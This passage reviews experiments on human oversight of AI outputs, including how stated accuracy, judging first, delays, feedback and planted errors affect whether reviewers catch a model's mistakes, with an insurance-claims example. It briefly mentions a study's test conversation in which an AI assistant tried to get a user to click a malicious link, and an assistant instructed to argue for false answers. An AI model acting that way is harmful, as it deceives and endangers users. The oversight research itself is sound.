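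People respond to an advisor's apparent quality even when they haven't seen the advisor's training. Across 129 data sets with 17,296 people, Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 32% of the way toward an advisor's answer when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Apparent quality was the only characteristic that independently predicted the overall weight of advice. A briefing can therefore change how much overseers defer to a model even if it contains no information about where they are better or worse than the model.

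### Learning where a model fails

Overseers might learn a model's weak spots by watching it work. People can usually predict which tasks another person will find hard, because they find the same tasks hard. AI models are less predictable because they can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Researchers call this uneven pattern the *jagged frontier*.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how an AI tool's failures on simple or complex tasks affect people's willingness to use it. Their 577 participants, all US adults, watched the tool attempt to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each one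 it drew correctly. A participant whose bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price paid that price and used the tool, so it was in her interest to bid what the chance was worth to her.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error in ten examples, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and wanted only to maximize her average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. From one error to five, the average bid fell by 6 cents, while this simple calculation gives a drop of 20. Some of the difference is reasonable, because ten examples are not many and success also depended on the participant's own prompt. Still, given the stakes, participants seem to have lowered their bids too little.

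Average bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones (23 and 25 cents, p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people more, since earlier studies had found that people think a model is less accurate after it fails at something easy. Participants' general expectations of AI did fall more after errors on easy diagrams (p = 0.036), but their bids were not significantly lower.

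This comparison averages each person's bids over easy and hard diagrams, so it can't show whether people bid more for the kind of diagram the tool had handled well. The insurance reviewer needs to make that adjustment. The participants also didn't check any outputs, so the experiment gives no evidence about how many errors they would have caught.

*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) comes closer to that question. Its 611 participants predicted how much water two imaginary crops would need. For one crop they had a simple rule that made them fairly accurate, and for the other they had to work out their own. They could hand over either prediction to an AI. The AI either made the best possible predictions for both crops or made systematic errors on one.

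The AI's errors on one crop affected how often people used it for the other, so they were not judging it separately on each task. When it erred on the hard crop, people handed over fewer predictions for the easy one, although its predictions there were as good as ever. When it erred on the easy crop, they tended to hand over more predictions for the hard one. Erlei and colleagues varied the AI's performance, so a written reliability figure for each task might have a different effect. But a model that is strong on easy claims and weak on hard ones matches the first case, so a reviewer who sees it struggle with hard claims may start to overrule it on easy ones.

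The quiz players learned more successfully. In another part of their game, AI teammates could answer without permission, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could silence an AI teammate for the rest of the match, and did so up to 30% more often on topics where the AIs did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by never silencing an AI, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The exception was a strong team that silenced its AI teammates too readily.

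These players saw at once whether an answer was right, and competition motivated them. Gor and colleagues also found that 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came later than they should have, when the AI might already have lost the team points. An insurance reviewer who hears about a wrong decision months later, if at all, has much less chance of learning this way.

### What separate figures need

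A company that knows where its model is weak can spare overseers this slow learning by stating the model's accuracy for each type of task. The overseer then has to recognize the type. Suppose the reviewer mistakes a quarter of the easy claims for hard ones and a quarter of the hard claims for easy ones, and these mistakes are unrelated to whether she or the model is right. The 350 claims she thinks are hard would include 200 easy ones. The model would be right about 283 of the 350 and she about 285, so keeping her own answers on them would add two correct answers per thousand claims instead of 24. Defining types by something visible in the file, such as a dispute over who was at fault, is therefore better than telling reviewers that the model struggles with "complex" claims.

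The model's error rate also has to differ between the types, and it may not if claims are sorted by how hard people find them. If the model made mistakes equally often on claims that people find easy and hard, both figures would be 90%, and the reviewer would learn nothing from having two. The company should look for types in the model's record of errors, then confirm the figures on new cases, because some types will have high error rates in that record by chance.

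The reviewer also needs to know her own accuracy on each type of claim. People misjudge their own accuracy, so the company would have to measure it by giving reviewers claims with known answers and no help from the model. In the example, the comparison that matters is between 58% and 70% on hard claims. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 250 hard claims, or 1,250 claims if the company draws them at random and only a fifth are hard. Most companies couldn't test each reviewer that thoroughly, but they could pool results from reviewers with similar experience.

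The manager could then write: "The model is right on about 98% of claims where nobody disputes fault and about 58% of claims where somebody does. Without the model, our reviewers are right on about 90% of the first kind and 70% of the second."

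## Ordering the review so that overseers judge first

Even after reading that statement, the reviewer will find the model's decision already in each file, and she may then read the file mainly for reasons to agree. A company can warn overseers to think for themselves, as in the warnings Vicente and Matute tested, but it can also arrange the work so that they have to. It could hide the model's decision until the reviewer has made her own, or show her the evidence without a decision. Several experiments on such arrangements separately scored the cases where the AI was wrong, so they provide evidence about error detection as well as acceptance.

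### Making people think before they see the advice

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*, to interrupt snap judgments. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such functions with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, but it chose the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

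In two ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove. The third column of results is an estimate derived from the other columns.

| Design | Right when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Right when the AI was right | Right overall |
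| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | n/a | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% | about 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | about 67% | 57% |

Forcing raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, and most of the additional rejections led to the right ingredient. People with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that a full first answer works better than a short wait.

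Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also used good advice less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) draws the same conclusion from the experiment. This matters more for an accurate model, which gives good advice more often. If the effects in the table carried over to a model with 95% accuracy, forcing would add about one right answer per hundred outputs and lose nearly five. Forcing would be worthwhile only if missing an error were at least five times as bad as rejecting a correct output. The estimated loss is rough, and people might treat a better model differently, but a company should expect reviewers who catch more errors this way to reject some good advice too.

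Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) and slightly lower on trust and preference, though those last two differences weren't significant. Across all the designs with AI advice, people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company shouldn't choose a design by asking which one its reviewers prefer.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. This difference appeared when the complete answer was scored, including the replacement. When the AI had the wrong ingredient, both groups improved about equally at picking the right one, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

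At least one later attempt failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was most pronounced among people with a low need for cognition.

### Judging first and then seeing the AI's answer

Having people judge first is usually meant to prevent *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested for anchoring in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, using a task modeled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials who use RisCanvi see its assessment first and disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

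In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave an assessment that fitted the testimony in two cases and contradicted it in the third. Participants did not know how accurate it was.

In the third case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But the people who judged first then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it, and only 43% of them were right at that step. In the other group, 34% were, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

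In the two groups, 14% and 20% of people accepted the wrong assessment outright, and over 40% of each group changed it to "medium." Counting every changed assessment as a caught error would give catch rates of 86% and 80%, although fewer than half of the participants reached the right verdict.

The second experiment had 260 people, nine cases and clearer testimony. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. Again, judging first produced better initial answers, but the advantage disappeared once people saw the AI's assessment. After seeing it, 31% of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

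A company that has reviewers judge first should therefore keep their first answers. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide, using the AI as a second opinion, and having a third party examine any disagreement. In the example from section 7, the reviewer's answers differ from the model's on 186 of 1,000 claims, which include 73 of the model's 100 errors. The reviewer would have to decide all 1,000 claims herself, and a colleague would have to settle the 186 disagreements. The other 27 errors, which she shares with the model, would still get through.

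Specialists may respond differently from the public. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings as present or absent. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and added a red flag if its confidence was 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output along with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after recording their own findings.

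Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On the findings where radiologists are least likely to disagree, so that the right answer is most certain, the two groups compare as follows:

| Order | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's output shown from the start | 62% | 4% | 2.1 |
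| Radiologist judges first | 66% | 6% | 2.0 |

Judging first seems to have made the radiologists more willing to disagree with the AI, but no better at telling its errors from its correct answers. The difference in catch rates is small enough to be due to chance.

Other comparisons are also mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Their predictions were most accurate when they made one judgment before seeing an algorithm's assessment and another afterward. Fogliato and colleagues call that gain marginal and report finding no difference in an earlier experiment of their own.

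### The cost in time and goodwill

Both groups of radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray on average, although individual times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a substantial difference. The groups differed more clearly in how they felt about the AI. Those who judged first found it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the others (p = 0.11). They also agreed less that it had made them faster, rating the statement 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for the others.

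A claims reviewer could lose much more time by judging first than the radiologists did. They had to examine every X-ray whether they saw the model's answer before or after judging, but she may approve most of the model's decisions after a glance. If she has to decide every claim first, the model no longer saves her any work. In the section 2 example, even a six-minute check wasn't worth making when the model was 99% accurate.

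Specialists may also refuse to judge first. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes interviews in which pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues suggest choosing the order case by case according to the AI's confidence. The insurance company could require its reviewers to judge first on the types of claim where the model does worst, and on a random sample of the rest.

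### When a first answer is hard to give up

A reviewer who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. Egocentric discounting gives some reason to expect this, and Fogliato and colleagues' results seem to support it. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's output, which is about 5% of the findings where they disagreed with it.

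They would have done better to change more of their judgments. The AI judged 94% of all findings correctly, and they judged 90% correctly. Each finding was either present or absent, so whenever they and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. These figures imply that it was the AI about two-thirds of the time.

However, the radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start also overruled it too often. In the end they disagreed with it on 9% of findings, compared with 11% for those who judged first, and the AI was again right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. Judging first can therefore explain only a small part of the excess overruling, though it may also have led radiologists to take disagreements less seriously. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had judged first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the others.

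People can have reasons other than stubbornness for rarely switching their answers. In Haduong and Smith (2024), *Raising the Stakes*, 85 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's answer, and judged again. They changed 12% of their decisions when their pay was fixed and 16% when mistakes cost them money. But these percentages include decisions where they already agreed with the AI, and the AI was wrong about half of the reviews, so they often had good reason not to switch.

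*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. This is partly reasonable, because agreement is evidence that both are right if the AI and the psychologist make errors independently.

To limit the damage, the company could ask the reviewer to state her confidence along with her first answer. Once it had checked her stated confidence against her results, it could use the rule in section 2 to choose between her answer and the model's.

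### Waiting and pausing

A delay gives people time to form a view without making them record it. They have no written answer to defend, but they may spend the time thinking about something else. Haduong and Smith cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which a delay before the AI's advice reduced anchoring. With the 30-second delay per output that Buçinca and colleagues used, a reviewer with a hundred claims would wait 50 minutes.

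*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used shorter delays, and only when a participant's trust in the AI was high. Participants answered a science question, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. When someone's trust was above 8, the program made them wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's next answer before they could give their final one. This reduced the number of wrong AI answers that participants accepted.

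When trust was below 5, a message that the AI was thinking appeared for ten seconds before the advice. This delay did not make people noticeably better at deciding when to follow the AI. The two delays had different purposes and were used at different levels of trust, so the experiment does not show that pausing after the advice generally works better than pausing before it.

Srinivasan and Thomason also ran their study with doctors, who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The doctors still accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. A high accuracy figure might also raise trust, and judging first would not fully protect reviewers from accepting more wrong answers as a result. To time the pauses, a company would have to keep asking reviewers how much they trust the model, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict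 trust well from behavior alone.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

If the reviewer sees only the evidence the model found, she has no decision to copy. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) criticizes forcing designs because they still explain only the machine's decision. An alternative, *evaluative AI*, gives evidence for and against each possible answer and recommends none of them. For a disputed claim, the reviewer might see the policy clause that favors denial next to the repair bill that favors approval.

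Fogliato and colleagues' results suggest that an AI's verdict influences people separately from its stated confidence. The AI flagged findings with a confidence of 60% or more, so findings with nearly equal confidence could look quite different on the screen. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%. Everyone could see the confidence levels, so the flag probably caused much of the larger jump in the first group.

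*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) looked at how people use evidence when they also have a verdict. The 208 participants saw eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two documents they could open on the same page. They chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

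Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, which gives a catch rate of 64% and a false alarm rate of 27% if requests for more research count as rejections. Neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly, but participants read less when they had one. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one.

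Everyone in the experiment had both the verdict and the evidence, so the results can't show whether the evidence helped or whether removing the verdict would have helped more. They do suggest that evidence should be easy to reach. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people clicked them only 10–28% of the time.

Reading evidence takes time, and reviewers who read it may make little use of the AI. In early trials, Warren and colleagues' participants concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. A reviewer who gets evidence but no verdict also depends on the model to find the right evidence. If the model leaves out a document that would change her decision, she may never look for it.

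Companies can also show the AI's verdict together with evidence against it. When participants' trust was high, Srinivasan and Thomason gave some of them reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and made final decisions more accurate. Showing such reasons every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them.

Less evidence supports holding back part of the AI's reasoning. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people had an AI's suggested solution when they looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

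### Giving the overseer part of the task

The company could also have the reviewer do the part of each task where the model is least sure, such as estimating a repair cost, and leave the rest to the model. That way, she doesn't have to overturn a finished decision.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with showing people an AI's answers. The study used 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, and the model got 46 right. Some participants answered alone. Others first saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. A third group worked on subtasks: the AI divided each question into steps, gave participants the steps on which it had low confidence, and combined all the answers into a final one.

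| Condition | Final answers right when the AI alone was right | Final answers right when the AI alone was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| People given subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the top two answers helped people by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right (p = 0.006). When it was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be chance (p = 0.21). Xu and colleagues see this as over-reliance, since people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong.

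The evidence for that reading is not strong. The difference between the two gains is 12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 26. Also, people who saw the AI's answers did no better or worse on its errors than people working alone, whereas Buçinca and colleagues' participants did worse.

Subtasks produced no such asymmetry and no overall gain. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points when the AI was right and rose by 1.2 when it was wrong, but neither change was significant. People had limited influence on these results because the AI asked for their help with only a fifth of the steps and then wrote the final answer itself. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of asymmetry to people not seeing the AI's answers, but the interface they describe showed people the AI's answers to the subtasks.

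Subtasks seemed to work best on questions that required looking up several separate facts. On 20 of these, 55% of the final answers were right, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. Subtasks failed completely on 17 conversations in which people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one, the assistant tried to get a user to click on a malicious link, but GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which dealt with the assistant's behavior. An insurance company that tries this approach should write the subtasks itself and leave the reviewer to judge whether the whole decision makes sense.

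### When to give the accuracy figure

The manager also has to decide whether reviewers should hear the model's accuracy before or after they give their first answer. None of these experiments varied both the stated accuracy and whether reviewers judged first, so they can't show whether judging first protects people from the effect of a high stated accuracy.

Judging first does not remove the effect of a stated accuracy figure. In the study by Yin and colleagues described in section 3, participants always made their own prediction before seeing the model's, and those who had read a high accuracy figure still switched to the model's prediction more often. That result concerns acceptance of the model's predictions, so the effect on error detection is unknown.

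Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants judged first, then saw a program's prediction and were told the program was 68% accurate. The participants rarely changed their answers. Agudo and colleagues think the order and the modest accuracy may both have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. That would take at least four groups, so that each order could be tested with both a high and a low accuracy figure.

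It may be better to show a reviewer the model's accuracy figure after she gives her first answer. If she already knows that the model is 95% accurate, she may put little effort into an answer she expects to abandon. If she learns the figure afterward, it can't have affected that effort, and she can still use it to settle a disagreement. This would take almost no time, but a single overall figure would work only once, because she would remember it when she opened the next file. If the company has separate figures for different types of claim, the screen could show the relevant one after each first answer, although she would probably learn those too in time.

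## Correcting the figure with feedback and known errors

The insurance manager told her reviewer that the model was 95% accurate, and the first hundred decisions contained ten errors. The developer had tested the model on easier claims. A correct figure can also go out of date, for instance when the developer updates the model or a storm brings in a new kind of claim. Experience could correct the figure if reviewers notice the errors and rely on the model less as a result.

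### An overstated figure

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, deliberately gave people an inflated figure. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class. They read that an AI was 85% accurate, then practiced on 15 students chosen so that the AI's accuracy on them matched that figure. Its actual accuracy on the test data was 66.5%. For the 36 students in the main part, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, so only 58% of the predictions people saw there were right.

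Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds for each student and 67% when they had 25. The prediction was on the screen throughout, so the extra time let them reconsider it. They rejected only about 10% of the other 28 predictions, seven of which were wrong, so they caught at most 40% of those seven. Overall, they accepted about 80% of the predictions of a model that was right 58% of the time. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, suspects a mistake in the published chart because the 10% is so low.

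The second experiment, with 479 people, included a group who worked without the AI. The others again read that the AI was 85% accurate, but its real accuracy was 60%. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 62% of the time. Three groups who saw the AI's predictions were right 36–38% of the time. A fourth group, who also saw that its confidence was low, were right 44% of the time. Overall accuracy was 61–62% in every group, because following the AI helped people when it was right.

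Rastogi and colleagues call this anchoring bias. Collins objects that people had good reason to defer because they had read the 85% figure and seen it confirmed in practice. The formula in section 2 supports his objection. If a person is right 62% of the time and her errors are independent of the model's, a model with 85% accuracy is right in 78% of their disagreements, while one with 60% accuracy is right in only 48%. Deferring was therefore sensible for the model participants had heard about.

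No group in either experiment received an accurate figure, so the results can't show how much the statement, the practice cases, and simply having a prediction on the screen each contributed to the deference.

### Experience with and without feedback

In Yin and colleagues' experiments (section 3), one summary of the model's score weakened the effect of the stated figure. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback on individual cases. Their participants received no accuracy figure, read only that the advisor might not always be correct, and had to learn its record from experience.

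Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of these by text message with a chat assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the participant, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the participant switched answers.

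The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. In the third experiment, which had 420 students, feedback was assigned at random, and some students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The fourth compared the assistant with human advisors, with 263 people as judges, and everyone got feedback. The table shows how many people switched on the fifth question.

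| Experiment | Advisor | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Chat assistant | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | Chat assistant | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Chat assistant | Yes | 67% | n/a | 21% |
| Third | Chat assistant | No | 38% | n/a | 48% |
| Third | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | n/a | 6% |
| Third | One-line hint | No | 19% | n/a | 16% |
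| Fourth | Chat assistant | Yes | 90% | 55% | n/a |
| Fourth | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | n/a |

With feedback, people relied much more on an assistant that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without it, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be chance.)

In the third experiment, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong, so the experiment also measured whether participants detected errors. Participants had originally answered that question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Among those who had talked to the consistently wrong assistant, 79% of those with feedback rejected its answer, compared with 52% of those without.

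Feedback on a good record had the opposite effect. When the assistant had been right four times out of four, only 33% of participants who received feedback rejected its wrong fifth answer, compared with 62% of those who received none. The participants who received feedback had some reason to trust the assistant, because Jones and colleagues had chosen the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently wrong about two of them, and the feedback revealed those mistakes too. But a company should expect feedback to bring its own reviewers' reliance closer to the model's record, and if that record is good, they may miss more of the errors that remain.

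In the fourth experiment, people relied heavily on the chat assistant before it had any record. They switched to its answer in 83% of the first conversations in which they disagreed with it, compared with 50% for a human advisor. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in an assistant after errors and gain little trust after successes. An overseer who never finds out about errors would keep her initial trust.

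People had some sense of when the assistant was wrong. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback switched to 81% of the true answers it argued for and 48% of the false ones. Yet those who had resisted false answers relied on the assistant just as much on the fifth question. They seem to have doubted individual answers without concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

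A claims reviewer might learn more from experience than these students did. In the first two experiments, the students got 49% of the questions right on their own, no better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to judge the assistant by. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants, in section 6, learned about advisors without feedback, partly by noticing how often a confident advisor agreed with them. Jones and colleagues tried to remove that clue by having every assistant, whatever its record, agree with the participant on exactly two of the first four questions. Their assistant also tried to mislead people when it argued for a false answer, and the students earned nothing for accuracy.

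### Giving up on a good model

Feedback can also make people abandon a model that outperforms them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by departing airline passengers. In four of the studies, some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true answers, some saw how their own (or another person's) forecasts turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus.

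The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Yet they were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform.

In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected far too much of the model. They thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could do so for only about six. People who had watched ten of its forecasts expected 15 or 16. They were right to lose confidence in the model, and their estimates were still too high. Their mistake was preferring an even less accurate forecaster, whose larger errors had barely reduced their confidence. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly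 right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

These participants had read that thoughtful analysts built the model, but they had no accuracy figure. A correct figure might have prepared them for the model's errors. The form of the feedback may also matter. After Yin and colleagues showed people their own total score next to the model's, they agreed with the model more. Dietvorst and colleagues gave feedback case by case on numerical forecasts, which are nearly always off by some amount. A company could therefore give reviewers running totals for the model and for themselves as well as individual results, though neither study compared the two forms of feedback.

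In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts slightly. Overseers can already overrule the model, which may make them less likely to abandon it, but they may not use this power well. Collins reanalyzed data from one of these studies and found that people who could change ten of the model's forecasts had made them less accurate on average.

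### Training with failures

Companies could also let overseers experience failures before the real work starts. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with 24 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterward which faults they had detected.

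In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the rates were similar, at 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from training.

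The training did not help the students catch another kind of failure. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the reverse result. Wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them look harder for missed alarms. Training an insurance reviewer on wrong denials may similarly do little to help her catch wrong approvals.

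*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with the same kind of simulation, in which one early failure helped people resist a later one of the same kind. The aid gave 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the end of their session. It misled 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail, and 2 of the 44 who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses between the two failures, trust fell sharply after the first and recovered only partly. They checked 97% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure, and this difference lasted for the whole two hours.

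Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information that contradicted it. A log showing that a reviewer opened every document is therefore weak evidence that she checked the decision.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following wrong automated advice. If "prevent" means "eliminate", this is compatible with both experiments, in which exposure to failures considerably reduced some errors. However, both were small, and neither followed people beyond a single session.

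### Feedback and planted errors in ordinary review

The insurance company can give its reviewers feedback by having a senior adjuster recheck a random sample of claims every week. The sample has to include decisions the reviewers accepted, because those are where the errors they missed will be. Each reviewer should see the evidence in every case she got wrong, along with the totals for herself and the model.

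Reviewers learn slowly from this feedback when the model is accurate. A model that is 95% accurate makes 50 wrong decisions in 1,000 claims, and a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, as in section 1, misses 35 of them. If the adjuster rechecks 20 of the reviewer's claims each week, the reviewer will hear about fewer than one missed error a week on average.

*Planted errors* give faster feedback. The company takes old claims with settled answers, attaches wrong decisions to some of them, and mixes them into the reviewer's work. As soon as she decides, the screen shows that the claim was planted and whether she caught the error. The company can also use these claims to measure her catch rate, which section 10 covers. It has to keep them out of the payment system. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that the planted errors should include every kind the company worries about.

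Planted errors also increase the share of wrong decisions the reviewer sees. If she normally sees five wrong decisions in a hundred and the company adds five more, 10 of the 105 decisions she sees are wrong. Suppose she has a d′ of 1.5, considers a missed error and a false alarm equally bad, and can't tell planted claims from real ones. Under the rule in section 2, her threshold should fall from 19 to 9.5. Her catch rate then rises from 11% to 23%, and her false alarm rate from 0.3% to 1.2%. In 1,000 real claims, she catches about six more errors and rejects about eight more correct decisions.

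The company gains from this only if a missed error is at least one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The company would also gain if she took extra care because planted errors are easier to find out about, but this calculation leaves that out. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors. Otherwise, they will conclude that the model is half as reliable as it is.

### How precise is "90% accurate"?

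Suppose the senior adjuster audits 100 randomly chosen decisions and finds 10 errors. The model's accuracy in the sample is 90%, but another 100 claims would probably have given a slightly different figure. A common way to calculate the range, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the accuracy in the sample, *n* is the number of audited outputs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* at 0.9 and *n* at 100, the interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. The model might make 5 or 6 errors in every hundred decisions, or 17.

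For the overseer with a d′ of 1.5 and equal costs, the lower end of this range warrants a catch rate of 39% and the upper end 13%, so an audit of 100 is too small to determine how suspicious she should be. It is still large enough to show that she should check, because the whole range is below 97.5%, the accuracy below which a six-minute check was worthwhile in section 2.

Larger audits narrow the range slowly. With 40 errors in 400 outputs, the interval is 86.7% to 92.6%, and with 100 errors in 1,000 it is 88.0% to 91.7%. These intervals account only for chance variation in the sample, not for mistakes by the adjuster or for future claims that differ from the audited ones.

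The manager could tell her reviewers: "In March, we audited 100 of the model's decisions and 90 were right. Its accuracy on claims like these is probably between 83% and 94%." Reviewers can then see how old the figure is and how much evidence supports it.

### When to change the figure

A company can decide in advance how many errors would justify changing its figure. This keeps it from changing the figure after every audit, when the changes would mostly reflect chance, and from never changing it, which may leave reviewers with a figure that is badly out of date.

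Suppose the stated figure is 95% and the company audits 100 random decisions a month. If the figure is right, each audit has a 2.8% chance of finding ten or more errors, so ten is a reasonable limit. The company would still have a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so when it finds ten or more errors, it should audit another 200 decisions and base the new figure only on those. Including the first audit would make the model look worse than it is, because the extra audit happens only after an unusually bad month.

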